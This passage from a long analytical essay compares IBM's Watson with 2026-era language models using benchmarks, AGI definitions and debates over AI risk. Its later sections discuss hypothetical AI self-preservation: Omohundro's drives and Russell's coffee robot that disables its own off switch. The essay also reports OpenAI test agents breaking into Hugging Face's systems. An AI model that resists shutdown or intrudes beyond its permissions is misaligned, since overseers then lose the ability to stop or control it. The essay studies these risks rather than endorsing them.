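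OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent on the full exam, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4 percent on only the questions without images, which Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) puts at 86 percent of the total. This difference can't account for much of the improvement, because Claude would have scored about 53 percent on the full exam even if it had got every question with an image wrong.

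Anthropic's recent models refuse some questions under the company's safety policies. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the exam and still scored 53 percent. Artificial Analysis labels the later Claude results "Default Fallback", which probably means that another Claude model answered the questions the first one refused. The 61.4 percent score may therefore not come from one model alone.

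In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30 percent of the official answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly confirmed this. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2 percent on it. Human experts score about 90 percent on HLE questions in their own fields, but no single expert could do so across all the subjects.

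### What high scores on closed questions leave open

A closed question has a known answer that an examiner can check. High scores on such questions are evidence against the view that language models are only better search engines. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is about how the forces are related on a block that slides along a rail while attached to a rod. A system that can solve many problems like this has gone well beyond medical Watson, which had trouble combining three facts about one patient.

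Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who wrote 73 of the exam's questions, told SciTechDaily that it is a reminder that intelligence requires "depth, context, and specialized expertise". The best models were then scoring between 40 and 50 percent. If low scores were evidence that the models lacked specialised expertise, the higher scores since then are evidence that they have acquired a good deal of it.

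Scale AI cautions that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed scientific questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, often without knowing whether it has an answer, and decide when the evidence is good enough, all of which the people who wrote the exam had already done.

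An average score is also a poor measure of how reliable a model is on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading AI companies on 544 tasks that most people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got between 96 and 98 percent right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed on every repeated attempt and every slightly different version of a task.

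Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with mistakes at random, will be right four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time. The Google team also chose tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so the results don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Tasks that depend on seeing, which Watson could not have attempted, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The result matters most to someone who wants to use a model without checking its work, because they can't assume that a model able to translate Palmyrene will almost always count the mugs correctly, as they could with a person.

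Closed exams also lack follow-up questions, which Ferrucci thought would show whether a machine understood. A language model can at least take the teaching test he proposed, since it can explain an answer and respond to objections, but we can't tell from its HLE score how well it would do.

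## Do the strongest systems of 2026 still fall short of general intelligence?

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have known answers, but much mental work takes hours or weeks and has no answer key. Researchers have also tested the strongest models on long tasks, unfamiliar games and original research. The results bear on three of the shortcomings people meant by "the gap" when they discussed Watson: its narrow range, limited ability to learn new tasks and limited grasp of meaning.

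### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then gives the same tasks to a language model working as an agent, which can use tools and take many steps without help. From the human times, METR predicts the agent's chance of success using a logistic curve, the kind of formula that turned Watson's scores into a confidence. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

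In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released that August, reached about two hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 still couldn't be trusted with every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

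A longer horizon also doesn't mean that a system can do a wider range of tasks. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The human times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who already knows the project might need much less time. In follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

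By May 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, used much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the technology journalist Hamza Faisal (2026) cites a press report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if they double every seven months.

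Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts exaggerate what models can do in practice. He compared forecasts based on them with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He found that models completed much shorter pieces of work on real research tasks than forecast. The task length at which OpenAI's models succeeded 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026.

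Naam's evidence covers few companies and hardly includes Anthropic, but it fits METR's own warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Both findings can be true because models have become much better at long tasks with a clear goal, but this improvement carries over only partly to work in which someone has to find out the goal.

### A profile of ten abilities

Time horizons cover a few technical fields, so they can't show whether a model has a person's range of abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that range directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They gave each ability a weight of 10 percent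 and adapted tests for people to AI systems. A score of 100 percent would mean AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
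| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

General knowledge, the ability closest to Watson's, was already nearly complete in 2023, when the total was only 27. This supports the view that answering factual questions is a small part of intelligence. But the total more than doubled in about two years, and most of the gain came from abilities that Watson lacked entirely or almost entirely, such as reasoning about new problems and interpreting sounds.

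The zero for storing long-term memories is a score for the ability to learn from recent experience and retain what was learned. Hendrycks and colleagues include recalling a film's story after a delay and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. A new employee who learns on Monday that a customer dislikes phone calls will still know it on Thursday. A language model can use such a fact while it is in the model's input text, but can use it in a later conversation only if software stores the fact and supplies it again.

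Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks that equal weights hide how serious it is when a model cannot retain anything new. Such a model would still get 90 percent if it had perfect scores on everything else, and he doubts that it should be called generally intelligent. He describes long inputs and external storage as ways to "fake persistence". That seems too harsh if the result is as good, since people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets. But the total can't show which weakness remains, so the separate scores for each ability are more useful.

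Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, helped write the paper. His scepticism is now easier to test, because he has endorsed a definition that a machine could meet. But the results are already dated, since they describe GPT-5, and later models may well score higher on vision or working memory.

### Learning a game without instructions

People can also learn tasks that nobody has prepared them for. Forbus and his colleagues at Northwestern listed this among the abilities Watson lacked, and a set of small computer games now tests it. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the games in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

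Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The solver can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In a hypothetical game, the solver might press a key, see a blue square move, find that grey cells block it, and guess that the level ends when the square reaches a red outline. It must then plan a route to the outline, and revise its guess if the level doesn't end there. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

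The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects still exist when covered and that some things pursue goals. A model that has read millions of books therefore has little direct advantage. The designers also checked that pressing keys at random almost never wins, apart from an occasional success on the first level.

The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two of them finished, so a typical person might still fail many of them.

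Scores depend on how many actions the solver takes. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the solver needs a, the score for that level is

score = (h / a)²

If the human needs 10 actions and the solver takes 20, the solver scores 25 percent. With 100 actions it would score 1 percent, so a program that tries everything until something works gets almost no credit. Extra credit for using fewer actions than the human is capped. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are weighted 1 to 5, so a solver that plays the first three as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent.

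When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, 0.50 percent, ahead of the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent, at a cost of $26,000. Astra would have earned that score if it had finished every level using about 26 percent more actions than the human baseline on each.

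### Why the same model also scored 99.9 percent

In a second setup, which used the same model with a different harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent. A harness is the software that shows a model each new screen, carries out its chosen action and determines how much of the earlier play it can see on the next turn. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports both results and notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher one.

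With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model chooses notes to carry forward. The other harness, a Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own features for managing the record of a long task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why such features matter, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting lets the model keep its reasoning from previous turns. The other, compaction, shortens a long record so that the model can continue to use it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these settings. Better memory within a game therefore probably explains most of Astra's higher score too.

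Some harnesses make scores misleading. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one variant of a game when given a harness that researchers had tailored to a few of the public games. In another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The improvement came from human strategies that worked in the first game but were useless in the second.

OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about the games and would help with any long task, so this objection barely applies to them. The 62.7 percent figure is better for comparing models, because the Standard harness is the same for all of them. The 99.9 percent is better evidence of what current technology can do when its parts work together. That score still involves memory only within one game, so it doesn't show that Astra would remember the game a week later.

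Practice on similar games could also have raised the scores, though it's impossible to tell from a score alone how a model prepared. The foundation suspected something similar on its earlier tests, after Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's numerical code for colours, which its instructions hadn't mentioned. To make such practice less useful, the designers made the private games different from the public ones.

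In the same paper, the foundation claimed that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. It built ARC-AGI-3 to exclude background knowledge. The rise in scores from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in about six months is therefore strong evidence against the claim, unless the developers trained their models on many similar games. If they did, the result would be closer to what IBM's team did for Jeopardy!, with much less human labour.

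### Research without an answer key

Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a winning position for the solver to discover, whereas researchers may not know whether there is anything to find. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that other researchers had written but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle.

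For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, processors for its experiments and access to the web. The researchers who had originally worked on the question then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders know the problem well because they have spent months on it.

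The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the papers received a 2 ("Reject") and a 1 ("Strong Reject").

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the original researchers had tried first. They tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly and presented the failures as findings. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that type would work, which one grader called "a huge leap".

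The agents could also ask other AI programs to review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they did not recognise which faults were fatal or that they needed to start again.

Kirgis and colleagues tested only two research questions, so they can't say how often agents would fail at research in general. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Nobody gave the same six days to human researchers who were new to the problem, and many of their papers might have been rejected too. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the rejections, though, because both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6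 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same faults.

METR's November assessment found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason, according to the article, is that developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check success automatically. A program can test whether code runs, but nobody can quickly judge whether a new line of research was worth choosing.

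Models can speed up research without being able to do it alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports what METR concluded after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement because Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public report.

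### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Three months after Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 percent, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that machines already had general intelligence. Two of the four researchers are philosophers, and the others work on computer science and linguistics.

They begin by assuming that human beings have general intelligence, and that it comes in degrees. It can't require superhuman ability, or no human would have it. They also consider many features of human thought inessential. They then propose to judge machines as we judge people, by what they do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use:

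1. Basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation, as in the Turing test.
2. Expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models have reached the first two levels. For the first level, they cite a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, according to Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which reprints part of the article. For the second, they cite a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with proving theorems, among other results. They don't require a machine to reach the third level, because very few people ever do.

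They also criticise sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes them calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism." The criticism is fair when someone invents a new requirement after the machine has met the old one. But critics such as Forbus and his colleagues don't deserve it, because they can ask today for what they asked for in 2012, a machine that notices what it doesn't know and adapts to new tasks.

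A weaker step in the argument is judging machines by the same evidence as people. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they explain this with a common factor called g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. The correlation between abilities makes an olympiad medal good evidence of what else a person can do, so we can safely assume that the medallist will also remember a conversation from last week. That assumption would be wrong for GPT-5, which scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 in storing new memories.

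A reply on a philosophy blog, *Turing cycles* (2026), makes a different objection, that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two terms meant the same thing. The first can describe an ability that a model has to some degree, even if the model hasn't reached the particular milestone that many people mean by the second, such as being able to do most jobs.

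### IBM's present view

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, is much more sceptical than the company was in its advertisements for Watson. On the podcast Decoder, he put the odds that current technologies will lead to AGI at 0 to 1 percent. IT Jungle (2025) and Business Today's *‘$1.5 trillion bets’* (2025) report the figure.

Krishna expects that reaching AGI will require combining language models with some other form of knowledge, according to Spoken Goods' summary of the podcast *Decoder with Nilay Patel*. One possibility is neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit facts and rules. This approach resembles Ferrucci's plan for Elemental Cognition. Krishna does consider language models useful for making businesses more productive, which is also the market IBM sells to.

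Most of his argument in IT Jungle is about money. He estimated that companies pursuing AGI had committed to about 100 gigawatts of data centres, at a cost of $8 trillion. They would need roughly $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest. This may be a good reason not to invest, but a machine could lose money and still be generally intelligent.

Krishna's odds are a judgement, and none of the three reports gives a calculation behind them. He also gave them in 2025, before the full version of ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The phrase "current set of technologies" is also ambiguous. A model that keeps notes, searches the web and writes programs to check its own work already combines a neural network with other tools. If such a system eventually qualified as AGI, Krishna could call it a new technology, but his critics could argue that it only added tools to the existing one.

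### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used the same definition. The table applies four definitions to the evidence so far.

| Source of the definition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | broad competence, including expert performance, judged by behaviour | met, in their view |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | all ten abilities at the level of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 |
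| *ARC-AGI-3* | learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Astra is close or equal on these games, depending on the harness |
| OpenAI's charter | outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | undecided |

On the last definition, EconoTimes points out that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of work tasks. Chen and Hendrycks could accept every number in the GPT-5 profile and still disagree about AGI. Chen and colleagues think a system can have a serious weakness and still be generally intelligent, as people can, while Hendrycks and colleagues lower the score for each missing ability. More test results can't decide which rule is better, because that depends on the purpose. Someone hiring a replacement for an office worker has good reason to prefer the stricter one.

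Other disagreements are about facts. Naam and the forecasters he criticises predict different lengths for the real tasks that models will finish next year, and researchers could use company records to check who is right. They could also repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models and with human newcomers as a comparison, and test whether a model with external notes remembers as well over several months as an employee does. Krishna's forecast is also factual, but it can't be tested until people agree on what counts as AGI and as current technology.

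### What became of the objections to Watson

The same distinction applies to critics' objections to Watson. Some were about what Watson could do and may not apply to later systems, while others depended on how people define understanding.

| Objection to Watson | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| It performed only one task | Answered for a wide range of work on a computer |
| It could not compose an explanation | Answered |
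| It could not reason about unfamiliar things without words | Largely answered by the game results, if practice does not explain them |
| It could not learn continuously by itself | Still holds in part, since models adapt during a task but depend on other software to retain what they learn |
| People had to prepare it for each new subject | Changed, since the need is now for tasks with results that a program can check |
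| Symbols meant nothing to it | Unchanged for anyone who accepts Searle's argument |

Melanie Mitchell's remark that a bigger Watson would not be humanlike still holds, but scaling up a different design has produced much of the range of abilities that Watson lacked. Scott Aaronson asked how many more steps like the one from chess to Jeopardy! it would take to reach the Turing test, and suggested 100 or 1,000. If we accept the GPT-4.5 result, a machine passed the test 14 years after Watson won at Jeopardy! That answers his question about conversation, but Ferrucci's teaching test is more demanding.

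The objection about preparation has changed the most. A language model can start on most subjects without the marked answers that Watson needed. But developers still make the fastest progress where they can mark results automatically, and the weak research papers and useless test designs come from areas where they can't. The main limit used to be facts, and is now judgement about what is worth doing.

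It is less clear whether Murray Campbell's objection about incomplete requests still applies. Language models can ask what someone meant, and they usually handle vague instructions well. However, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. He relied on his own impressions and feedback from other users, which are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. The agents in the shadow evaluations had a related problem with clear requests. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, even though the agents had received strict instructions about length.

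## Does distance from human-level intelligence make fear of AI unfounded?

In the 2016 interview in which he discussed incomplete requests, Murray Campbell also called fears of AI overblown. The year before, his IBM colleague David Buchanan, a member of the Watson team, had written an opinion article about why he was not afraid, and another colleague, Guruduth Banavar, had said in an interview that machines do not choose their own goals. Their arguments have different premises. Only Campbell's depends on the size of the gap between AI and human intelligence, although all three can sound as if they were saying that nobody needed to worry because Watson was nowhere near human intelligence.

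### Three reassurances from IBM

Campbell told Eadicicco it was going to be "decades before this stuff is really going to be important." He considered AI safety worth researching, but he thought the big danger at the time was that people would fail to use AI and lose its benefits in health care, education and self-driving cars.

Buchanan (2015), in *No, the robots are not going to rise up and kill you*, objected to a standard science fiction plot in which people build an AI to do an unpleasant job, it becomes conscious, and it decides to kill everyone. He found the second step suspect, and called the assumption that building intelligence will automatically produce consciousness the "consciousness fallacy". He defined intelligence as the ability to analyse the world and reason about it in a way that makes action more effective, and consciousness as what grounds experience and awareness. Deep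 Blue and Watson beat the best human players, but in his view neither was at all conscious.

Buchanan concluded that an intelligence without consciousness has no reason to rise against us, and that AI would probably keep getting its "root volition" from people. He also thought companies had no reason to give a product its own will, because there is no business value in a self-driving car that wants to go to college.

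In October 2015, Selyukh asked Banavar a different question, whether a human would always oversee the machine's work. He replied that someone has to give a cognitive system its goal, but the system can then work towards it without supervision. He did not expect anyone to build such systems to direct themselves, and he left final responsibility for a diagnosis with the doctor.

| | Campbell | Buchanan | Banavar |
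|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | AI will be dangerous only when it is far more capable | Intelligence does not bring consciousness with it | People give machines their goals |
| Second premise | That is decades away | Without consciousness, a machine has no reason to turn on people | A machine pursuing a goal that people gave it stays under their control |
| Conclusion | Nobody needs to worry yet | AI may be much less dangerous than people believe | People remain in control |

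Campbell did not state his first premise, and Banavar did not state his second premise or his conclusion. Their remarks are reassuring only if we supply these missing steps.

If a machine matched people at every mental task, Campbell's second premise would be false. Buchanan's and Banavar's premises would be no less plausible than before, since a machine with all of a person's abilities could still lack awareness or get all its goals from people. The progress of language models since 2016 therefore weakens only Campbell's argument. Any objection to the other two has to rest on a flaw they already had in 2016.

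Buchanan's first premise is reasonable, and Searle would have agreed that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. But Deep Blue and Watson are weak evidence for the premise, because both were narrow and a machine with a person's full range of abilities might be different. Buchanan also admitted that scientists can't agree on what consciousness is, so it is hard to be sure that a given machine lacks it. This matters for his further claim that ethical problems about how we treat AI "evaporate" if the AI is not conscious.

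Critics reject his second premise. The US Chamber of Commerce relied on a similar premise in 2016, when it told the White House that fears of rogue AI are based on the idea that machines can obtain sentience. Some fears are based on that idea, but sentience does not appear in the best-known arguments about dangerous machines.

### The robot that fetches coffee

AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

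The argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) starts by defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. A chess robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so letting that happen would be very bad for its goal. More energy and computing power would help it play better, so it has reason to acquire them. The same reasoning works for almost any other goal. It doesn't require the robot to be aware of anything, to dislike people or to fear death.

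The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also argued that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's selection of responses to the White House's 2016 request for comments, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, includes his list of urgent research problems. One is how to keep the pursuit of future reward from giving a program an incentive to resist human interference, so that people can halt even a very capable system in an emergency.

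Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so if it understands this, the harmless request gives it a reason to disable its own off switch.

Some invented numbers show why. Say the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for anything else. There is a 20 percent chance that a child is in its way where only the owner can see her, and if so, the owner will press the off switch. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee 80 percent of the time, for an average score of 0.8. If it disables the switch, it always delivers the coffee and scores 1. The robot isn't trying to harm the child, but her safety isn't part of its goal.

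The owner could add a penalty for disabling the switch. Any penalty above 0.2 would make the robot leave the switch alone, but the robot might then lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. Omohundro expected this kind of behavior, saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would treat barriers as problems to solve.

Russell's remedy is to have the robot try instead to do what its owner wants, while remaining uncertain about what that is. If hitting the child is worth −10 to the owner, the average value of disabling the switch is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2.

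| The robot's choice | Only coffee counts | The owner's wishes count |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | 1 | −1.2 |
| Leave the switch alone | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The robot now has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the owner will use it only when something is wrong. That reason holds only as long as the robot remains uncertain about her wishes and she judges well. If the robot became sure it knew her wishes better than she did, it would no longer have a reason to leave the switch alone.

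The coffee example is an answer to both Buchanan and Banavar. The robot doesn't need to be conscious to have a reason to resist its owner, and she gave it the goal herself. Banavar's second premise is false if following a goal literally can require something that the person who set it would never accept.

### Why Watson had no reason to resist

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the argument, although very smart people continue to dispute it loudly. Some of them have a point, since Deep Blue played chess for years without trying to prevent anyone from switching it off.

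*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, explains why a chess program would not try to prevent its computer from being unplugged. The program chooses among the moves in its search space, the set of possibilities its programmers defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. Unplugging the computer is not a chess move, so no amount of extra computing power would lead the program to consider how to prevent it.

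This is right about both Deep Blue and Watson. Watson could choose an answer, a bet or a clue, or stay silent, and none of these choices could have affected whether IBM turned it off. So Watson was harmless in this respect because it was narrow, regardless of what it was conscious of. But this is a fourth reassurance, and like Campbell's, it does depend on the gap. A language model working as an agent can write and run programs on a computer, so its search space includes that computer's own controls and often other computers. Buchanan's and Banavar's arguments had the same fault in 2015, but it mattered little while machines could act only inside a game.

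Another weak point in Omohundro's argument is its assumption that powerful systems will pursue a single, consistent goal. He defended it with an example from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro thought that a machine able to improve itself would find and remove such inconsistencies. That may be true of a machine that can rewrite its own program, but a language model gets its tendencies from training, and nothing guarantees that they serve a single goal.

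### Would decades have been long enough?

Oren Etzioni, who had criticised IBM's claims for Watson, made a fuller case against alarm than Campbell did. In *AI Is not out to Get Us*, a 2016 interview in Scientific American, he called existing programs "narrow savants" and said the existential risks were decades if not centuries away. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams tried for several months, and none scored above 60 percent.

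Etzioni had also asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of AI when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense. None of them expected it within ten years, 67 percent put it 25 or more years away, and 25 percent said never. He accepted that AI could doom the human race over a thousand years, but he didn't want that possibility to distract people from AI's effects on jobs, its use in weapons, and programs that discriminate against loan applicants.

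Other experts were less confident that human-level AI was so far away. A White House report from the same year, which MIRI quotes, cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The two polls used different questions and surveyed different people, so comparing them can't show who was right. But they show that expert opinion was too divided to support a confident forecast that human-level AI was decades away, and neither poll supports a forecast of centuries.

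Even with a correct forecast, Campbell's conclusion would depend on the assumption that preparing for the danger takes less time than the danger takes to arrive. If it takes 20 years to learn how to control very capable machines, and such machines are 25 years away, researchers have to start within five years.

Several people who responded to the White House thought that work on AI safety should begin early. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted public funding for research on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems occurred. Andrew Critch of MIRI noted that machine learning researchers often build something and see what happens, which is quick and usually harmless. He argued that nobody should develop superintelligent machines that way, so researchers should start on a theory of how such machines behave before anyone could run one.

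The White House report took a middle position. It said concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not they were justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term ones. Campbell, who thought safety research worthwhile, might well have agreed. The dispute was about how urgent the research was, and a forecast that human-level AI is decades away matters a great deal to that question.

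### Machines that look cleverer than they are

Campbell and Etzioni saw the limits of existing AI as a reason not to worry, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered those limits dangerous. In *The Singularity* (2015), he dismissed the idea of machines that surpass us and take over the world as something like an urban legend. He wrote that the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence."

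Each step towards relying on machines makes sense at the time. A calculator is faster than pencil and paper, and a navigation system finds the way better than most drivers. Dennett thought that if something like Watson became better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors would be morally obliged to use it, and a doctor who defied it would risk a malpractice suit. But people tend to credit a useful machine with more understanding than it has, so they will trust it with tasks its designers never intended. They may also lose the skills they would need if it failed.

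The Bangkok panel rejected Watson for Oncology's treatments more often than the doctors' own. The danger is that a doctor might still have deferred to it because Watson had won a quiz show, or because of an advertisement.

Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, wrote that current AI is dangerous "chiefly" because people might mistake it for strong AI, by which he meant general intelligence. He wrote that turning Watson into a convincing agent would be like turning a hand calculator into Watson, and that IBM's advertisements misleadingly suggested Watson could hold a conversation. He wanted the law to treat humanlike touches in such products as false advertising. He also proposed licensing the people who operate powerful AI systems. Applicants would take a reversed Turing test, in which they would act as the judge and have to find the system's weaknesses to get a licence.

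This proposal is sensible for a machine like Watson, because an expert could describe its limits. It would be harder to apply to the language models of 2026, which can answer questions that most specialists cannot but can also miscount coffee mugs. Dennett also thought that machines should remain tools, with no purposes of their own, and that keeping them that way would "take some doing." Developers have since put much of their effort into agents that work for days without a person's help.

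People can trust a machine too much even if it doesn't seem humanlike. In 1983, the Reagan administration proposed a missile defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative, that might have had to respond to a Soviet launch within seconds, too fast for a person to check the alarm. Many computer scientists objected that a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Early-warning systems had already reported a moonrise and a flock of geese as missiles, and people had caught the errors. The proposed system would have been as narrow as Deep Blue, and this would have made it more dangerous, because it would have lacked the general knowledge needed to recognise a false sensor reading.

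Better AI makes some of these mistakes less likely, but it also encourages people to hand over more decisions, so Dennett's worry remains as the gap narrows.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed." Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had reasoned. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

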